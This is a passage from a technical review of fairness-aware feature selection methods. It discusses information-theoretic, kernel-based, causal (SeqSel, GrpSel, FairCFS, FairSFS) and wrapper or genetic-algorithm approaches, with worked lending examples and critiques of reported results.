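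Khodadadian and colleagues intended this because such a feature satisfies equalized odds, so anyone who considers that the right standard will not object. But the product is also zero when only demographic parity holds. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) writes the demographic parity gap as I(A; Ŷ) and the equalized odds gap as I(A; Ŷ | Y), and proves that these and a third gap, I(A; Y | Ŷ), cannot all be zero if the groups have different base rates. Because a product of gaps can be zero while one of them is large, a developer who cares about a particular gap would do better to measure that gap.

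Like equalized odds, the discrimination coefficient also misses bias in the recorded outcomes. In the COMPAS data, a feature that perfectly tracked who was arrested again would have a coefficient of zero, even if the arrests depended heavily on where the police patrolled.

Another weakness is that adding a feature can never lower the discrimination coefficient. Khodadadian and colleagues required this property, so no feature can have a negative discrimination value. But some features narrow gaps between groups, as a feature for career breaks might in Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring example. Because that feature reveals gender, the coefficient could only penalize it. Dutta and colleagues describe an alternative measure for cases where the developer can change a model's inputs and observe its decisions. This measure can be negative. In one example, a feature that masks the disparity caused by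 another contributes −1/2 bit.

Researchers disagree about how to define the shared-information factor. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. In the classic test case, two coins are flipped independently and the outcome records both results. The original 2010 definition gives the coins one bit of shared information about the outcome, while the definition that Khodadadian and colleagues use gives them none. If the coins were a feature and a protected attribute, the discrimination coefficient would be zero under both definitions because the coins are independent. If they were slightly dependent, however, the two definitions would give very different coefficients.

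Exact Shapley values also become impractical as the number of features grows, because they require the coefficient of every subset, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Each shared-information term needs its own optimisation. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are also far more possible profiles than people in Adult. *MINERVA* (2025), which uses a neural network to estimate mutual information for ordinary feature selection, notes that mutual information has long been difficult to compute. Dutta and colleagues avoid some computation for a related measure, the information about the group that a set of features shares with the final decision. This measure never decreases as features are added and cannot exceed I(A; Ŷ), so they skip the supersets of any set that comes close to that limit.

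Another option is to score whole candidate sets without dividing the score among features. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) does this with I(Y; A | X), the information that the group still gives about the outcome once the features are known, and provides confidence intervals for its estimates. (Some causal methods use conditional independence as the selection rule.) A score of zero means that a model with these features would gain nothing from knowing the group, but the features may still reveal the group. For example, a set that includes a perfect proxy for race always scores zero because race adds no information to it.

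### Selecting features without outcome labels

All of these scores need recorded outcomes as well as protected attributes. A lender entering a new market may know its applicants' features and race but have no repayment records yet. *Fairness-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for such data, called FUFS. It searches for a small set of features that keeps as much of the information in the full set as possible while being only weakly related to the protected attributes.

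FUFS compares features through the similarities they imply between people. A kernel is a function that turns two people's features into a similarity score. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel that Xing and colleagues use gives 1 for identical people and approaches 0 as they become more different. For n people, the scores form an n × n matrix. FUFS computes one such matrix, K, from all the unprotected features, another, K_M, from the selected features, and another, K_P, from the protected attributes. The alignment of two matrices is

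ρ(K, K_M) = Tr(H K H K_M)

where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the average of each row and column, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The alignment is large when people who are similar according to one matrix are also similar according to the other. *Kernel Alignment for Unsupervised Feature Selection via Matrix Factorization* (2024) traces alignment back to Cristianini and colleagues and credits Xing and colleagues with adding protected attributes to its use in unsupervised selection.

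FUFS then chooses the selected features M, and a second set G from the features it leaves out, to maximise

ρ(K, K_M) − α ρ(K_M, K_P) + α ρ(K_G, K_P)

ρ(K, K_M) rewards features that preserve the original similarities, and ρ(K_M, K_P) penalises features that reveal the protected attributes. The last term rewards placing strong proxies in G, where they cannot be selected. Searching all the subsets would take too long, so FUFS gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1 in each set, adds a penalty on the total weight, and improves the two sets of weights in turn. It then selects the features with the highest weights in M.

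FUFS computes K_M from the selected features jointly, so it can detect proxies like the two coins. With an RBF kernel, the coins have a positive alignment with their exclusive-or. The alignment is zero with a linear kernel, because that kernel multiplies the values of each feature and adds up the results, which amounts to scoring the features one at a time.

Xing and colleagues compared FUFS with five unsupervised selectors that ignore fairness, using four datasets on US communities, adolescents, Google+ users and online comments. After selecting features, they divided each dataset into two clusters and measured how well the clusters matched known classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. They measured fairness by balance, which is the smallest share of any cluster that belongs to either protected group and can be at most 0.5.

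| Dataset | Clustering accuracy, FUFS | Best other selector | Balance, FUFS | Best other selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.204 | 0.208 |
| Adolescents | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.407 | 0.380 |
| Google+ users | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.301 | 0.228 |
| Comments | 0.701 | 0.803 | 0.409 | 0.334 |

FUFS had the best balance on three datasets and came close on the communities data. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on every dataset except the comments data, where it lost ten.

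These figures probably overstate the method's performance. Xing and colleagues tried seven subset sizes, from 10% to 40% of the features, and reported the best result on each measure. On the comments data, FUFS reached its accuracy of 0.701 with 40% of the features and its balance of 0.409 with 15%, so no single subset achieved both. The selector with an accuracy of 0.803 on the same data had a balance of just 0.009, but its other figures also came from the best-performing subset sizes.

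Accuracy is a weak test on two of the datasets, the adolescents and the comments data. The normalised mutual information between clusters and true classes, which runs from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.013 on either dataset for any selector. The clusters were almost unrelated to the classes, so there was little accuracy to lose. None of the tests involved training a classifier, so they don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose if it used FUFS and later wanted to predict repayment. The method also needs a similarity score for every pair of people, which would be about 2.4 billion scores per matrix for Adult.

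### Using dependence to find sensitive features

In the methods described so far, the developer already knows which attributes to protect. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, use kernels to help decide which ones to protect. They start with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the same alignment divided by (n − 1)². HSIC depends on the scale of the data, so they use a normalised version to compare features. They prefer it to mutual information because it does not require estimating probability densities.

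In this method, a person first names the features that might be sensitive, such as sex or marital status. The method then computes the dependence between each feature and the outcome, and flags the named features whose dependence is at or above the median for all features. It does this on the theory that a feature that both divides people into groups and helps predict the outcome will lead to unequal results. A developer can use the flags to decide which groups to examine, but the method does not select inputs for the model.

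On the Adult dataset, the method flagged marital status and relationship, but not age, sex or race. Relationship includes the category "husband", which makes it a proxy for sex. On COMPAS, the method flagged race and age but not sex, and on a law school dataset it flagged race but not sex. On a Taiwanese credit dataset, it did not flag sex, education or marriage. Pelegrina and colleagues also trained random forests and found that error rates differed more between groups defined by features with a stronger dependence on the outcome.

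The median is a questionable threshold because it depends on which other features are in the data. The Taiwanese dataset contains months of repayment history that predict default well, and its median was 0.279, compared with 0.064 on Adult. If the bank had also recorded a dozen irrelevant features, the median would have fallen and the method might have flagged sex, even though men's and women's loans would have been the same.

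Pelegrina and colleagues also conclude too much from the low score for race on Adult, which they take to mean that race will not lead to disparate results. They checked error rates but not approval rates. Jones and colleagues report that the share of people with high incomes in Adult differs by 10 percentage points between racial groups, about half the difference between men and women. An accurate model would reproduce much of the racial difference.

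Gaps affecting small groups are especially easy to miss. For two yes-or-no variables, the normalised measure is approximately their squared correlation, which depends on the size of the groups as well as the gap between them. With the same gap and the same overall rate of positive outcomes, a group making up 5% of the population produces about a fifth of the score of one making up half.

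## Selecting features with causal tests

A score based on statistical dependence treats every link between a feature and race alike, but a lender may consider some links acceptable. If incomes differ by race, a model that uses income will approve racial groups at different rates. Many people would still think it fair to lend on the basis of income, but would object if the same difference arose because the model used postcodes. They regard income as an admissible feature, one through which race is allowed to influence the decision. Causal feature selection usually starts from such a judgment, which has to come from outside the data, and looks for other features that give race no further influence on the decision.

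### Causal graphs and interventional fairness

Suppose the lender's causal graph has arrows from race to income and postcode, from income to savings, and from income and savings to repayment. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way they point. Here the path from race to savings runs through income.

Suppose also that 70% of one group and 40% of the other have high incomes, and that 60% of people with high incomes have savings, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 48% of the first group and 36% of the second have savings, so savings carry information about race. They carry none among people with the same income, because conditioning on income blocks the path between race and savings.

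Conditioning can also open a path. Household size and race might be unrelated but both affect where people live. Among people with the same postcode, household size would then give some information about race. A variable like postcode, with two arrows pointing into it, is called a collider. It blocks a path unless the analysis conditions on it or on one of its effects.

Conditioning on income means comparing people who have the same income. An intervention, written do(income = high), means giving someone a high income regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into income and leaves the others in place. *Capuchin* (2019) presents a method for repairing biased training data and uses interventions to define fairness. Users of the method only have to separate admissible features from inadmissible ones, and do not need a causal model.

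Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Data Integration*, applied this idea to feature selection. If W stands for the admissible features and A for the protected attribute, a classifier satisfies interventional fairness when

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(W = w)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(W = w))

for every prediction y, every pair of groups a and a′, and every set of values w. If someone could change a borrower's race while holding income fixed, the distribution of the lender's predictions would stay the same.

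How strict this definition is depends on which features are admissible. If none are and nothing in the graph affects race, the definition amounts to demographic parity. If every feature is admissible, any model that leaves out race complies, which is fairness through unawareness. If only income is admissible, a lender could approve everyone who has both a high income and savings. This rule would be fair by the definition even though it would approve 42% of the first group and 24% of the second.

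### The two phases of SeqSel

Galhotra and colleagues' algorithm, SeqSel, starts with the protected attribute, the admissible features, the outcome and a set of candidate features. It does not need the causal graph. Instead, it tests the data for conditional independence in two phases:

1. For each candidate X, SeqSel looks for some subset of the admissible features, possibly the empty one, that makes X independent of the protected attribute. It keeps X if it finds one.
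2. SeqSel then tests whether each remaining candidate is independent of the outcome, given the admissible features and everything it kept in the first phase. It keeps the candidates that pass.

Suppose the lender treats income as admissible and considers four candidates: savings, loan length, the borrower's preferred language for letters, and postcode. Loan length is unrelated to race, so it passes the first phase without any conditioning. Savings pass once SeqSel conditions on income. With income held fixed, neither feature would change with race, so neither would a prediction based on income and these two features.

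Preferred language and postcode go on to the second phase because both depend on race even among people with the same income. If neither affects repayment, both pass, although either could help a model guess a borrower's race. The justification is that a model that predicts repayment as well as the data allow would not need them.

Suppose instead that postcode does affect repayment, perhaps because insurance costs more in some neighbourhoods. Postcode then fails, and so does preferred language. Preferred language has no effect on repayment, but it predicts race, race predicts postcode, and postcode predicts repayment. In this example, the second phase keeps both proxies or neither.

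Galhotra and colleagues prove that the features from both phases satisfy interventional fairness, under assumptions discussed below. But SeqSel does not find every feature that satisfies it. Suppose that family wealth, which the lender does not record, raises both income and savings. Savings still depend on race through income, but conditioning on income now opens a path from race to savings through wealth, because income is a collider. Savings therefore fail the first phase, even though they would not depend on race if the lender could set everyone's income. Finding such features requires data from interventions. In a synthetic dataset with 1,000 variables, SeqSel missed one feature for this kind of reason. Missing a feature can reduce accuracy, but it does not make the model less fair.

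SeqSel needs the protected attributes of past borrowers for the first phase and their outcomes for the second. The classifier itself does not use the protected attribute. A lender with no repayment records could run the first phase alone. (Galhotra and colleagues later adapted the approach to data in which the protected attribute is unobserved.)

### Testing features in groups

In its first phase, SeqSel may test each candidate once for every subset of the admissible features, which means 2ᵏ tests per candidate if there are k admissible features. Every test has a small chance of finding a dependence that isn't there, so testing many candidates produces many mistakes. Galhotra and colleagues' second algorithm, GrpSel, runs fewer tests by testing candidates in groups.

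GrpSel first tests all the candidates together. If they are jointly independent of the protected attribute, it keeps them all. Otherwise, it splits them randomly in half and repeats the procedure on each half. The second phase works the same way. With 1,000 candidates and a single proxy, the first phase takes about 20 tests for each subset of admissible features, compared with 1,000 for SeqSel. This reduction shrinks as the number of proxies grows, because fewer groups pass.

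Galhotra and colleagues counted the tests on four datasets. One of these, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), is a US survey of health care use, and the task is to predict hospital visits. They used two versions of it. The first treats an arthritis diagnosis as admissible, and the second also treats mental health as admissible. They also created extra features by combining existing ones, which partly explains the high counts for small datasets.

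| Dataset | Tests by SeqSel | Tests by GrpSel |
|---|---|---|
| MEPS, one admissible feature | 343 | 247 |
| MEPS, two admissible features | 420 | 390 |
| German Credit | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS | 257 | 83 |
| Adult | 125 | 23 |

To count mistakes, Galhotra and colleagues generated synthetic data with 1,000 records and up to 1,000 features. SeqSel wrongly dropped about 5 features that were independent of the protected attribute when there were 500 features, and about 47 when there were 1,000. GrpSel made no such mistakes with up to 900 features and fewer than 5 with 1,000. At the default significance threshold of 1%, one would expect about 5 mistakes with 500 features and about 10 with 1,000. Galhotra and colleagues do not explain why SeqSel made so many more than that with 1,000 features.

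At worst, dropping a harmless feature lowers accuracy. Keeping a proxy is the more serious mistake for fairness, and testing in groups may make it more likely. For example, a standard chi-squared test at the 1% threshold might detect a proxy 97% of the time when testing it alone. With the same amount of evidence, a joint test of that proxy and 99 harmless, independent features would detect it only about 17% of the time. If the group passes, GrpSel keeps every feature in it, including the proxy. Galhotra and colleagues used a different test, based on kernels, but any joint test can miss a weak signal among many irrelevant features. It would have been useful to know how many proxies each algorithm wrongly kept in the 1,000-feature experiment.

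### Results on real data

Galhotra and colleagues trained logistic regression on the selected features and measured the odds difference, which compares true positive and false positive rates between groups. Using all the features gave the highest accuracy and the largest odds difference. Using only the admissible features gave a small odds difference but much lower accuracy. On MEPS and German Credit, SeqSel and GrpSel kept the odds difference small without losing much accuracy.

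With test thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05, accuracy was 83% to 84% on MEPS and 73% to 76% on German Credit. Approving everyone in German Credit would be 70% accurate, so the selected features had only modest predictive value there.

They also tried a simpler method, which trains a model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and removes the features that contribute most. It found some proxies but missed others, and reduced unfairness less than GrpSel did.

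On COMPAS, every method left a larger odds difference. Galhotra and colleagues had treated the time of a defendant's release from jail, which was correlated with race, as admissible. Interventional fairness lets race act through an admissible feature, so choosing other features more carefully could not have removed this influence. The COMPAS result shows that causal fairness does not guarantee group fairness, although Galhotra and colleagues justify measuring the odds difference by arguing that it does. Release time also seems hard to justify as a legitimate route for race to affect a prediction of reoffending.

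A second measure, the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute given the admissible features, follows their definition more closely. With GrpSel, it was 0 on both versions of MEPS and on COMPAS, 0.002 on German Credit and 0.01 on Adult. For the true outcomes, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.03. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that the predictions are independent of the protected attribute, although on Adult a third of the original dependence remained. Comparing predictions with true outcomes is a weak test, because a model that predicted the same outcome for everyone would score zero.

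The strongest evidence for the causal approach comes from an experiment that changed how strongly the protected attribute affected the outcome in the test data. The odds difference stayed at zero with SeqSel and GrpSel but rose by as much as 15% with earlier methods that alter the training data. Those earlier methods adjust for a bias of a particular size, so the adjustment is wrong once the bias changes. SeqSel and GrpSel need no adjustment because the features they select carry no information about the protected attribute.

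### When the tests fail

The proofs assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences except those that the causal graph implies. Effects that cancel out violate this assumption. In the earlier example, 48% of the first group had savings. Suppose that in the second group, which has fewer high earners, 75% of high earners and 30% of everyone else have savings. If 48% of the second group therefore have savings too, having savings is independent of group membership in the data, even though the effects that cancel out are still in the graph.

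SeqSel would keep savings because they are independent of race without any conditioning, and a feature has to pass the test with only one subset. But if the lender held everyone's income low and approved people with savings, it would approve 20% of the first group and 30% of the second. Features that reveal a group only in combination, like the two coins and their exclusive-or, also violate faithfulness. SeqSel and GrpSel would both keep the two coins. GrpSel would test them together first and detect that the pair depends on the protected attribute, but it would then split the pair, and each coin would pass separately.

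The second phase also assumes a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that predicts as well as the chosen features allow. Real classifiers fall short of this. For example, if the chance of repayment rises steeply at low incomes and then levels off, logistic regression cannot fit the curve with a single income term. It may then give weight to postcode if that helps correct the error, even when postcode would be useless to a perfect model. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers can often use the second-phase features to predict better. When they do, race influences the prediction by a route that the proof rules out. Since these features can improve predictions only when the assumption fails, and may then make them unfair, a lender would be safer skipping the second phase.

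Small samples cause a different problem. SeqSel keeps a feature when a test fails to find a dependence, and tests miss more dependences in smaller samples, so the algorithm keeps more features when it has less data. Suppose that 30% of one group and 40% of another have some feature. A test at the 1% threshold would detect the difference about three-quarters of the time with 1,000 people, half from each group, but only about one time in seven with 200. Tests within income brackets use fewer people, so they are even less likely to detect a difference.

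*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* warns that low rejection rates do not establish conditional independence. A more cautious lender could estimate how strongly each feature depends on race and keep it only if the estimate's whole confidence interval is close to zero.

Fitting a complete causal graph would not avoid these problems, because it relies on similar tests or on other assumptions. Monjezi and colleagues also found that equivalent graphs of the same data can lead to opposite conclusions about fairness. Cohausz (2025) found in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* that background knowledge helps. For example, a developer can rule out any graph in which a person's income affects their race.

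### Who decides what is admissible

SeqSel's results depend on which features people treat as admissible. Savings pass the first phase if the lender treats income as admissible, but fail if the lender admits only loan length, because savings are then still linked to race through income. Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider this a serious flaw. They argue that there are no clear criteria for choosing admissible features, so the same feature can be fair or unfair depending on who chooses them.

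But some judgments about fairness cannot come from the data. Ling and colleagues mention the 1973 admissions figures from Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were accepted. Much of the difference arose because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If choice of department is admissible, the overall gap may be fair. Someone who thinks the university should have offered more places in the subjects women chose might disagree. No independence test can settle that disagreement, and a method with no explicit step for deciding what is admissible may still rely on an implicit assumption about it.

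Their other objection is that the first phase of SeqSel keeps every feature that is independent of race, including features that have nothing to do with repayment. A lender can remove the irrelevant ones by running an ordinary feature selector on the features that pass. Under the same assumptions, any subset of those features remains fair.

### FairCFS and Markov blankets

Ling and colleagues propose FairCFS, an algorithm they later published in *Fair Feature Selection* (2024). It relies on Markov blankets rather than a list of admissible features. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) defines a variable's Markov blanket as the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest. Under faithfulness, each variable has exactly one. It contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects,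 called spouses.

In the lending example, race has no causes in the data. Its blanket contains income and postcode, which race affects directly, and household size, which is a spouse because it also affects postcode. Given these three features, savings provide no further information about race.

FairCFS uses independence tests to find the blankets of the outcome and the protected attribute. It considers only features in the outcome's blanket, which in theory contains all the information needed for prediction, and applies two rules:

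- If a feature is outside the protected attribute's blanket, FairCFS keeps it if it is independent of the attribute given that blanket.
- If a feature is in both blankets, FairCFS keeps it if some subset of the other features in the protected attribute's blanket makes it independent of the attribute.

The first test is redundant in theory. By definition, every feature outside the blanket is independent of the attribute given the blanket, so a feature can fail only because of a testing error. The second rule keeps spouses and removes direct causes and effects, which no conditioning can separate from the attribute. With accurate tests, FairCFS therefore keeps every feature in the outcome's blanket except those with a direct causal link to the protected attribute.

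This can produce odd choices. The lender would have to drop income, because race affects it directly, but could keep savings, which race affects through income. If it then approved everyone with savings, it would approve 48% of one group and 36% of the other. It could also drop postcode and keep an insurance premium that depends on postcode. In both cases, changing a borrower's race would change the prediction.

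Ling and colleagues' proofs do not rule this out, because they condition on the protected attribute's entire blanket. They guarantee that race has no further influence once its direct effects are known, which in practice treats those effects as admissible. FairCFS replaces the human judgment with a fixed rule, and that rule allows race to act through postcode.

Ling and colleagues tested FairCFS on seven datasets with three types of classifier. The table gives their results for logistic regression. CFS selects the outcome's blanket without considering fairness, so comparing it with FairCFS shows the effect of the fairness rules. The gap is the absolute demographic parity gap in percentage points.

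| Dataset and protected attribute | Accuracy, CFS | Accuracy, SeqSel | Accuracy, FairCFS | Gap, CFS | Gap, SeqSel | Gap, FairCFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 72.7% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 10.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67.6% | 63.0% | 57.2% | 24.1 | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Taiwanese credit, sex | 80.6% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Law school, race | 89.2% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
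| Online courses, sex | 68.6% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| School mathematics, sex | 91.9% | 82.1% | 91.9% | 13.0 | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| School Portuguese, sex | 92.8% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 6.0 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

FairCFS had a smaller gap than CFS on six of the seven datasets, and Ling and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to that of the other selectors. They report an average accuracy loss of around one percentage point for logistic regression. The loss relative to CFS averages 2.4 points and reaches 10 on COMPAS.

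In the Taiwanese data, the model using FairCFS's features almost certainly made the same prediction for everyone. Of the 30,000 clients, 6,636 defaulted, so predicting that nobody will default gives an accuracy of 77.88% and a gap of zero. FairCFS had exactly the same results. Its zero gaps on the law school and online course data suggest the same explanation. On German Credit, FairCFS was slightly less accurate than approving every loan.

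Any selector can close the gap by removing so much information that the classifier treats everyone alike. The two school datasets are the only ones on which FairCFS avoided this and kept nearly all of CFS's accuracy. On those, it widened the gap by 0.6 points in mathematics and narrowed it by 0.3 in Portuguese. The datasets have only 395 and 649 students, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

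FairCFS also performed poorly with the other classifiers. With k-nearest neighbours, which classifies each person by the outcomes of the most similar people in the training data, its accuracy on the Taiwanese data was 37%, compared with 71% to 72% for the selectors that ignore fairness. Ling and colleagues explain that many features in that dataset were directly linked to gender, so FairCFS deleted important information. A lender that considered some of those features admissible could have kept them.

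Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that FairCFS is less reliable on small datasets. It runs tests to find the two Markov blankets, then runs more tests to choose among their members, so errors in the first step carry over into the second. Both steps assume faithfulness. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) relaxes this assumption for ordinary blanket discovery, which might eventually help with proxies that work only in combination.

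### Features that arrive over time

A lender might buy new data about the same past borrowers every month and want to decide whether to use each feature as it arrives. Researchers call this streaming feature selection. *Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts FairCFS to this setting with an algorithm called FairSFS.

FairSFS keeps two sets, one of features related to the protected attribute and one of selected features. When a feature arrives, FairSFS adds it to the first set if it depends on the protected attribute, given the features already in that set. Otherwise, FairSFS selects the feature if it depends on the outcome, given the features already selected. After each arrival, FairSFS also checks the first set for features that are unconditionally independent of the protected attribute, and selects those that help predict the outcome. This step recovers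 spouses, which are features, such as household size, that share an effect with the protected attribute.

The order in which features arrive can change which ones FairSFS selects, so a lender could end up with a different model from the same data. If income arrives before savings, FairSFS puts income in the first set. Savings are then independent of race given income, so FairSFS selects them. If savings arrive first, FairSFS has nothing to condition on, finds that they depend on race, and puts them in the first set. Income is added to that set when it arrives. FairSFS still never selects savings, because its later check tests them without conditioning and again finds that they depend on race.

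Duan and colleagues tested FairSFS on the same seven datasets and got results similar to those of FairCFS. With logistic regression on COMPAS, FairSFS had an accuracy of 57.1% and a demographic parity gap of 1.8 points, compared with 67.3% and 21.3 points for OSFS, a streaming selector that ignores fairness. On the Taiwanese data, FairSFS again had an accuracy of 77.88% and a gap of zero. Duan and colleagues concede that it was considerably less accurate than the other streaming selectors on German Credit and COMPAS, but describe its overall accuracy as competitive.

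FairSFS also cannot recover a feature that it rejected as redundant. A record of missed rent payments, for example, might add nothing about repayment when it arrives, because the features already selected contain the same information. If the lender then drops one of those features, such as postcode, because it is a proxy for the protected attribute, the rent record may become useful again. *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with an algorithm that builds one causal graph around the outcome and another around the protected attribute. When the algorithm removes a proxy, it can bring back a feature that was redundant only because of that proxy.

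## Selecting features by testing trained models

SeqSel and FairCFS choose features before the lender trains its classifier, so the lender learns how the classifier treats each group only at the end. A wrapper method measures this during the search on held-out borrowers, whose records play no part in the training. The search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a subset of the features.
2. Train a classifier on that subset.
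3. Measure its accuracy and the gap between groups on held-out borrowers.
4. Use the results to propose another subset, or stop.

A wrapper can reveal problems caused by the classifier itself, such as logistic regression giving weight to a postcode that a perfect model would ignore. The lender needs to know the race of the held-out borrowers for the third step, but not of new applicants. Many wrappers use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and holds out each part in turn, so they need the race of every past borrower in the data.

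Suppose the lender trains classifiers on four subsets and gets these results:

| Features | AUC | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Repayment history and income | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Repayment history and postcode | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.77 | 0.12 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who repaid a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lender has to decide how much AUC to give up for a smaller gap.

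### Putting a weight on unfairness

Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, settle this with a fixed exchange rate. They judge each new feature by what it adds to

score = AUC − w × unfairness

where w is the unfairness weight. If the lender uses the demographic parity gap as its measure of unfairness, the full set has the best score in the table for any weight below 0.4, and repayment history alone has the best score for any weight above it.

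A search that adds one feature at a time may miss the best subset. At a weight of 0.2, repayment history alone scores 0.726. Adding income lowers the score to 0.724 and adding postcode lowers it to 0.720, so the search stops, although all three features together would score 0.746.

Belitz and colleagues tested the score with six statistical measures of unfairness, three types of classifier and four datasets, one of them simulated, for 72 combinations in total. They used five weights between 0 and 4 for each combination. Unfairness fell as the weight rose for most pairings of measure and classifier. In a few combinations, unfairness was low from the start, and neither it nor accuracy changed with the weight. At higher weights, the search also selected protected attributes and features known to be unfair less often.

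Accuracy fell along with unfairness. Belitz and colleagues describe the loss as generally proportional and acceptable, but AUC and unfairness have no common unit, so "proportional" depends on the measure. For example, the combined equalized odds measure of Le Quy and colleagues can reach 2, while a demographic parity gap cannot exceed 1, so the same weight can be much harsher with one measure than the other. The highest weight, 4, is severe with any measure, because a model with an AUC of 0.74 then scores better than one that gives everybody the same prediction only if its unfairness is below 0.06.

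Ling and colleagues compared FairCFS with other methods in *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023). One of these, which they call Auto, appears to be this method, and they found that it did well on both accuracy and fairness.

Belitz and colleagues present their method as procedural fairness because it discourages the use of unfair features. But the penalty depends entirely on outcomes, so the search could still keep a proxy that narrowed the gap.

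A single weight can also exclude reasonable subsets. No weight gives repayment history and income the best score in the table, yet a lender that accepts a gap of up to nine points would want that subset because it has the highest AUC within the limit.

### Genetic algorithms and the Pareto front

The alternative is to search for the whole Pareto front. A subset is on the front if every other subset that does better on one objective does worse on the other. In the lender's table, the front includes every subset except the pair of repayment history and postcode, because replacing postcode with income gives the same AUC and a smaller gap.

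*Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Rehman, Nadeem and Malik, 2022) searches for the front with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. Each candidate is a string of ones and zeros that records which features it includes. The algorithm trains a classifier for every candidate, picks the better candidates as parents, and creates new ones by mixing two parents' strings and occasionally flipping a digit. The paper uses NSGA-II, a well-known version that favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives and, among those, the ones in sparsely populated parts of the front.

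The two objectives were the demographic parity gap between men and women and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with the true positive rate. With XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the most accurate subset on Adult had an F1 score of 0.719 and a gap of 17.7 percentage points. The fairest subset had an F1 score of 0.0012 and a gap of less than 0.1 points.

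An F1 score that low means the classifier identified almost none of the high earners. When Rehman and colleagues used a simpler genetic algorithm to minimise the gap alone, all three of their classifiers had an accuracy of 76% on Adult, the same as predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. On German Credit, a support vector machine (a classifier that separates the classes with a boundary) already had a gap of zero with all 20 features. Its accuracy of 70% and F1 score of 0.82 were the same as if it had approved every loan.

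These subsets belong on the front because no subset can have a gap smaller than zero, but no lender could use them. *Can Fairness Be Automated?*, a paper on software that automates model building, warns that treating fairness solely as an optimisation problem can have harmful side effects.

### Putting accuracy first

Brookhouse and Freitas (2022), in *Fair Feature Selection with a Lexicographic Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm*, argue that a search for the whole front wastes effort on such subsets. Their algorithm instead ranks the objectives. It compares two candidates on accuracy first, and considers fairness only if their accuracies differ by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.01.

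They measure accuracy by the geometric mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A classifier that predicts the same outcome for everyone scores zero, even if most people have that outcome, because one of the two rates is zero. This rules out the useless feature subsets at the end of the Pareto front.

Fairness consists of four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1. Three are based on differences between groups in approval rates, false positive rates and false negative rates. The fourth, consistency, is the extent to which people receive the same prediction as their nearest neighbours in the data, and it does not use the protected attribute.

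Brookhouse and Freitas did not want to rank these four measures, so their algorithm compares the two candidates under all 24 possible orders of importance. In each order, the first measure on which the candidates differ by more than 0.01 decides the winner, and the candidate that wins more orders counts as fairer. This is equivalent to a majority vote among the measures that differ by more than 0.01, because each of them decides the same number of orders (six each if all four do). A candidate that is slightly better on three measures therefore beats one that is much better on the fourth, even if the fourth is the approval gap the lender cares about.

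The accuracy threshold can also make the choice of subset depend on which subsets are compared. Suppose the lender sets it at 0.035 and uses only the demographic parity gap as its fairness measure. Repayment history and income then beat the full set, because the AUCs differ by only 0.03 and the two features give a smaller gap. Repayment history alone beats repayment history and income for the same reason. But the full set beats repayment history alone, because their AUCs differ by 0.04, which is above the threshold.

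The algorithm also copies one good candidate unchanged into each new generation so that good candidates aren't lost. To choose this candidate, it shortlists those whose accuracy is within 0.01 of the highest and picks the fairest, unless that candidate is barely fairer than the most accurate one.

In the experiments, each search ran for 50 generations of 101 candidates. With three-fold cross-validation, this required training about 15,000 random forests. The first generation included some candidates with about a tenth of the features and others with up to half. If every feature had started with a 50% chance of inclusion, nearly all candidates for a dataset with 128 features would have had between 50 and 80 features.

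Brookhouse and Freitas tested the algorithm on 21 problems, each pairing one of seven datasets with a protected attribute. Compared with using all the features, it improved several fairness measures significantly and made no significant difference to accuracy overall. On German Credit with age as the protected attribute, the demographic parity gap fell from 16 points to 6, while the geometric mean rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.59.

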